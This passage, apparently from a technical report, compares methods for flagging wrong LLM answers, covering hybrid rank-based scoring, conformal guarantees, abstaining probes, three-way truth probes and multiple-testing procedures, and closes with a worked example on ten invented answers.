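
A probe's score and an output probability are on different scales, so some methods convert each to a rank first. Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification, or HUQ, combines output confidence with a density score, meaning one based on the distance from the training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues apply it in these steps:

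- Rank a set of held-out answers by density score and again by output uncertainty (one minus output confidence).
- Treat a new answer as familiar if its density score is below a cutoff. If it is also fairly confident, rank its output uncertainty among the familiar held-out answers.
- If it is familiar but its output uncertainty is above a second cutoff, rank that uncertainty among all the held-out answers.
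- If it is unfamiliar, take a weighted average of its two ranks.

The held-out answers also determine the two cutoffs and the weight. Suppose an unfamiliar answer ranks 900th out of 1,000 by density score and 300th by output uncertainty. With a weight of 0.6 on density, its combined rank is 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 300 = 660.

The next table compares HUQ with a linear regression on distances and output confidence. It gives PRR for Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same dataset ("familiar") or on the other datasets in the study ("unfamiliar").

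| Test | Output confidence | HUQ, familiar | Regression, familiar | HUQ, unfamiliar | Regression, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.405 | 0.609 | 0.816 | 0.770 | 0.681 |
| Science exams | 0.582 | 0.653 | 0.542 | 0.644 | 0.598 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.308 | 0.353 | 0.283 | 0.122 |
| Medical questions | 0.356 | 0.506 | 0.575 | 0.355 | 0.304 |
| Chat summaries | 0.218 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.229 | 0.314 |

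The regression beats HUQ on four of the five familiar datasets, but the reverse is true on four of the five unfamiliar ones. HUQ is the safer choice because it never does noticeably worse than output confidence here, though it does no better on three of the unfamiliar datasets. Its result on general knowledge improved when it was trained on other datasets, which suggests that its settings depend partly on luck. Both methods add 5% to 8% to the running time, compared with 350% for semantic entropy with five samples.

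### Falling back on output confidence

HUQ has a design problem that only larger changes in the data expose. When an answer looks unfamiliar, HUQ gives weight to the density score, which is itself a trained score and may no longer work. Stacey and colleagues designed Hybrid Back-Off to do the opposite, relying less on training as answers become less familiar:

- Measure the Mahalanobis distance of the new answer from the training data.
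- Find the share of training answers that are closer, *R*.
- Give output confidence a weight of *R* + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, and give the probe the rest.
- Average the ranks of the two scores with those weights.

For an answer at the centre of the training data, the method weights the probe and output confidence equally. At *R* = 0.3, output confidence has a weight of 0.8, and from *R* = 0.5 upwards the method uses output confidence alone. This is very cautious, because half of the training answers have an *R* above 0.5. On familiar data, the probe's average weight is only about an eighth.

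The table gives PRR on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Output confidence | Regression | HUQ | Hybrid Back-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

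Even a small weight on the probe improved results on familiar data. In the last three rows, Hybrid Back-Off matches output confidence, so it keeps the probe from making results worse but can't catch a confident error. On long answers, where output confidence is useless, Hybrid Back-Off did worse than the probe alone. Its PRR on familiar data was 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.32 for the probe on both models.

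Stacey and colleagues used one of the three short-answer datasets to choose between two versions of the method, and this slightly favours the method. Their version also ranks each answer against the whole test set, whereas a live service would have to rank it against stored answers.

### Conformal prediction

None of these methods promises a particular error rate. Conformal prediction does, under one strong assumption. For a reliability probe it works as follows:

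- Hold out graded answers that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
- Give each a "strangeness" of one minus the probability that the probe assigned to the true label. A wrong answer with *p* = 0.3 has a strangeness of 0.7.
- For a 90% guarantee, take the 90th smallest of the 99 values as the cutoff.
- For a new answer, keep each label ("right" or "wrong") whose strangeness is at or below the cutoff.

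If the cutoff is 0.7, an answer with *p* = 0.1 keeps only the label "right". The York answer, with *p* = 0.335, keeps both labels because their strangeness values, 0.335 and 0.665, are below the cutoff. The system could then pass that answer to a person.

To prove this, suppose the new answer is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 answers is equally likely. The strangeness of its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof doesn't require the probe to be calibrated or even good, but a bad probe makes the method keep both labels more often.

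The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because an answer that keeps both labels counts as a success. If 60 of 100 answers keep both, all ten permitted failures could be among the other 40, and a quarter of those 40 clear verdicts would be wrong.

A service worried about misses can apply the same reasoning to wrong answers only. With 99 held-out wrong answers, it sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new wrong answer then has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold. But this can cause many false alarms. If the tenth-lowest score is 0.04, the system will flag every right answer that scores 0.04 or more.

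### Probes that answer only when confident

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used ideas from conformal prediction to decide when to trust a probe that reads the model's internal states at the end of the prompt. The probe predicted which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give after writing out an explanation. If the probe was confident, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the explanation. On 27 text-classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

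Other probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They gave a confident prediction for 15% to 83% of prompts, depending on the dataset, and were right in over 90% of those cases. But when Ashok and May tried to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, their probes did little better than chance. Ashok and May suggest that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise such errors. This failure is not general, because Phillips and colleagues' probes read the same position and did much better on trivia. Still, letting a probe abstain when it is unsure doesn't help if the probe has no useful signal.

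Instead of the standard threshold, Ashok and May used the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on held-out data were right. This targets the error rate among clear verdicts, which is what a user cares about, but the proof above does not cover this method. Picking the lowest threshold that reaches 90% also favours thresholds that reached it by luck. On one test of whether the model would follow a required output format, the probe was right only 84% of the time.

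### A third verdict

Some statements are neither true nor false to a model because it has learned nothing about their subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes with a third category for such statements. They used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some of which involved invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

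They trained three linear probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and converted the three scores to probabilities that add up to 1. Instead of reading a fixed token, each probe learned from the tokens with the strongest signal in the part that completes the claim ("Latvia" in a sentence about Riga). A conformal step then measured the strangeness of each verdict:

strangeness = [1 − (probability of the verdict − highest probability of any other verdict)] / 2

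The leading verdict has a strangeness of 0.25 when the three verdicts have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and this rises to 0.475 when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The probe abstains if its strangeness is above the 90th percentile for held-out statements. Abstaining is different from answering "neither", which is a verdict that the model has no information.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that the 16 models they studied have a separate signal for "neither", in addition to those for true and false. A simpler two-way probe gave high scores to some statements about invented places. A "neither" result could indicate that the model is making up an answer about something it has never encountered. It would help less with errors caused by a strong false association. The statements were written in advance, so these results may not apply to a model's own answers.

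### Where the guarantee stops

A conformal guarantee holds on average over all answers of the kind held out. Suppose a system is guaranteed to miss at most 10% of errors, and 50 of the next 1,000 errors concern cities of culture. The system could miss all 50 and still meet the guarantee, provided it missed no more than 50 of the other 950. Such misses are likely to be concentrated in failure regions.

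Setting a separate threshold for each region restores the guarantee there, but requires wrong answers already identified in that region. For questions about cities of culture, limiting misses to 10% requires at least nine wrong answers. With only nine, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, which may flag nearly every answer on the subject.

The guarantee also fails when the questions change. If the threshold was set on trivia and people start asking about medicine, the new answers are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones, so the error rate is no longer bounded. Ashok and May tested their multiple-choice and sentiment probes on datasets left out of both training and threshold-setting. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, whereas it had risen slightly on familiar data. The probes also skipped 81% of the computation, compared with 65% on familiar data. The averages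 for familiar and unfamiliar data cover different sets of tasks, but these results are what one would expect if the probes become overconfident on unfamiliar data.

### Testing several signals at once

Flagging an answer when *any* signal looks bad causes more false alarms. If four signals each flag 10% of correct answers, and their errors are independent, together they flag 34%.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, limit the total with a method from statistics. They first collect questions that the model answers correctly. For each signal, they calculate how often those questions look at least as bad as the new one:

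*p*-value = (1 + number of correct questions with an equal or higher signal) / (1 + number of correct questions)

The method sorts the signals' *p*-values (not the probe's scores) from lowest to highest and compares each with its own cutoff. With four signals and a limit of 10% false alarms, the cutoffs are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, and a safety margin lowers them slightly. One signal can trigger a flag by itself only if it is worse than it was on nearly 99% of the questions the model answered correctly. Four moderately bad signals can trigger a flag together if each is in the worst 4.8%. The method requires at least 83 correctly answered questions, because with fewer, no *p*-value could be as low as 0.012.

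Li and colleagues report that their procedure had good AUROC on two question sets across four model families, while the individual signals did well in some cases and poorly in others. But the signals all measure how much 20 sampled answers differ, so none can catch an error the model repeats every time. The labels also favour such signals, because a question counted as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 answers matched the reference. A question with 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones therefore counted as a failure. The procedure would suit the more varied signals in this report, but its guarantee limits only false alarms, not misses.

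### A rule applied to ten invented answers

The following ten answers are invented. The upper bound is the 95% bound on the probe's score, "changed" is how many of five rewordings gave a different answer, and the local error rate is measured on similar graded questions.

| Answer | Score, *p* | Upper bound | Changed | Local error rate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.20 | Wrong |
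| 2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.15 | Right |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 3 | 0.20 | Right |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.40 | Right |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.10 | Right |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.05 | Right |

The basic rule flags an answer if its score is at least 0.5. The other rules also flag an answer if the upper bound is at least 0.5, at least two answers change, or the local error rate is at least 0.35.

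| Rule | Answers flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Score or upper bound | 1, 6, 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Score, upper bound or sensitivity | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Score, upper bound, sensitivity or region | 1 to 8 | 1 | 4 |

The upper bound and the region each remove one miss and add one false alarm, while sensitivity removes one miss and adds two false alarms. None of the signals flags answer 9, which is wrong.

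The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The next table gives each false alarm a weight of 1 and lists the weighted total of errors for three different weights on a miss.

| Rule | Miss costs 0.5 | Miss costs 1.5 | Miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Score, upper bound or region | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| All four signals | 4.5 | 5.5 | 14 |

A trivia app might use the score alone, while a service that gives drug doses would use every signal. Half of these answers are wrong so that each signal has errors to detect. In practice, fewer answers would be wrong, and catching each additional error would usually cause more false alarms than it does here.

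The same reasoning gives a threshold for a calibrated score. If a miss costs *C* times as much as a false alarm, flagging an answer pays when *p* × *C* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means

threshold = 1 / (1 + *C*)

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.09 if a miss is ten times as bad, and 0.01 if it is 99 times as bad. The upper bound is rather crude by this standard. Answers 6 and 7 have the same score and bound as the poorly supported answer described earlier, whose averaged score was 0.26. If that average is accurate, flagging them is worthwhile only when a miss is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. A second classifier that combined all the signals into one calibrated probability could apply the formula directly, without a separate cutoff for each signal.

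The score, upper bound and region together flag five answers, with two misses and two false alarms. Lowering the threshold on the score alone until it also flags five would give three misses and three false alarms. Combining the signals has no advantage at eight flags, because a threshold of 0.08 on the score alone flags exactly the same answers as all four signals.
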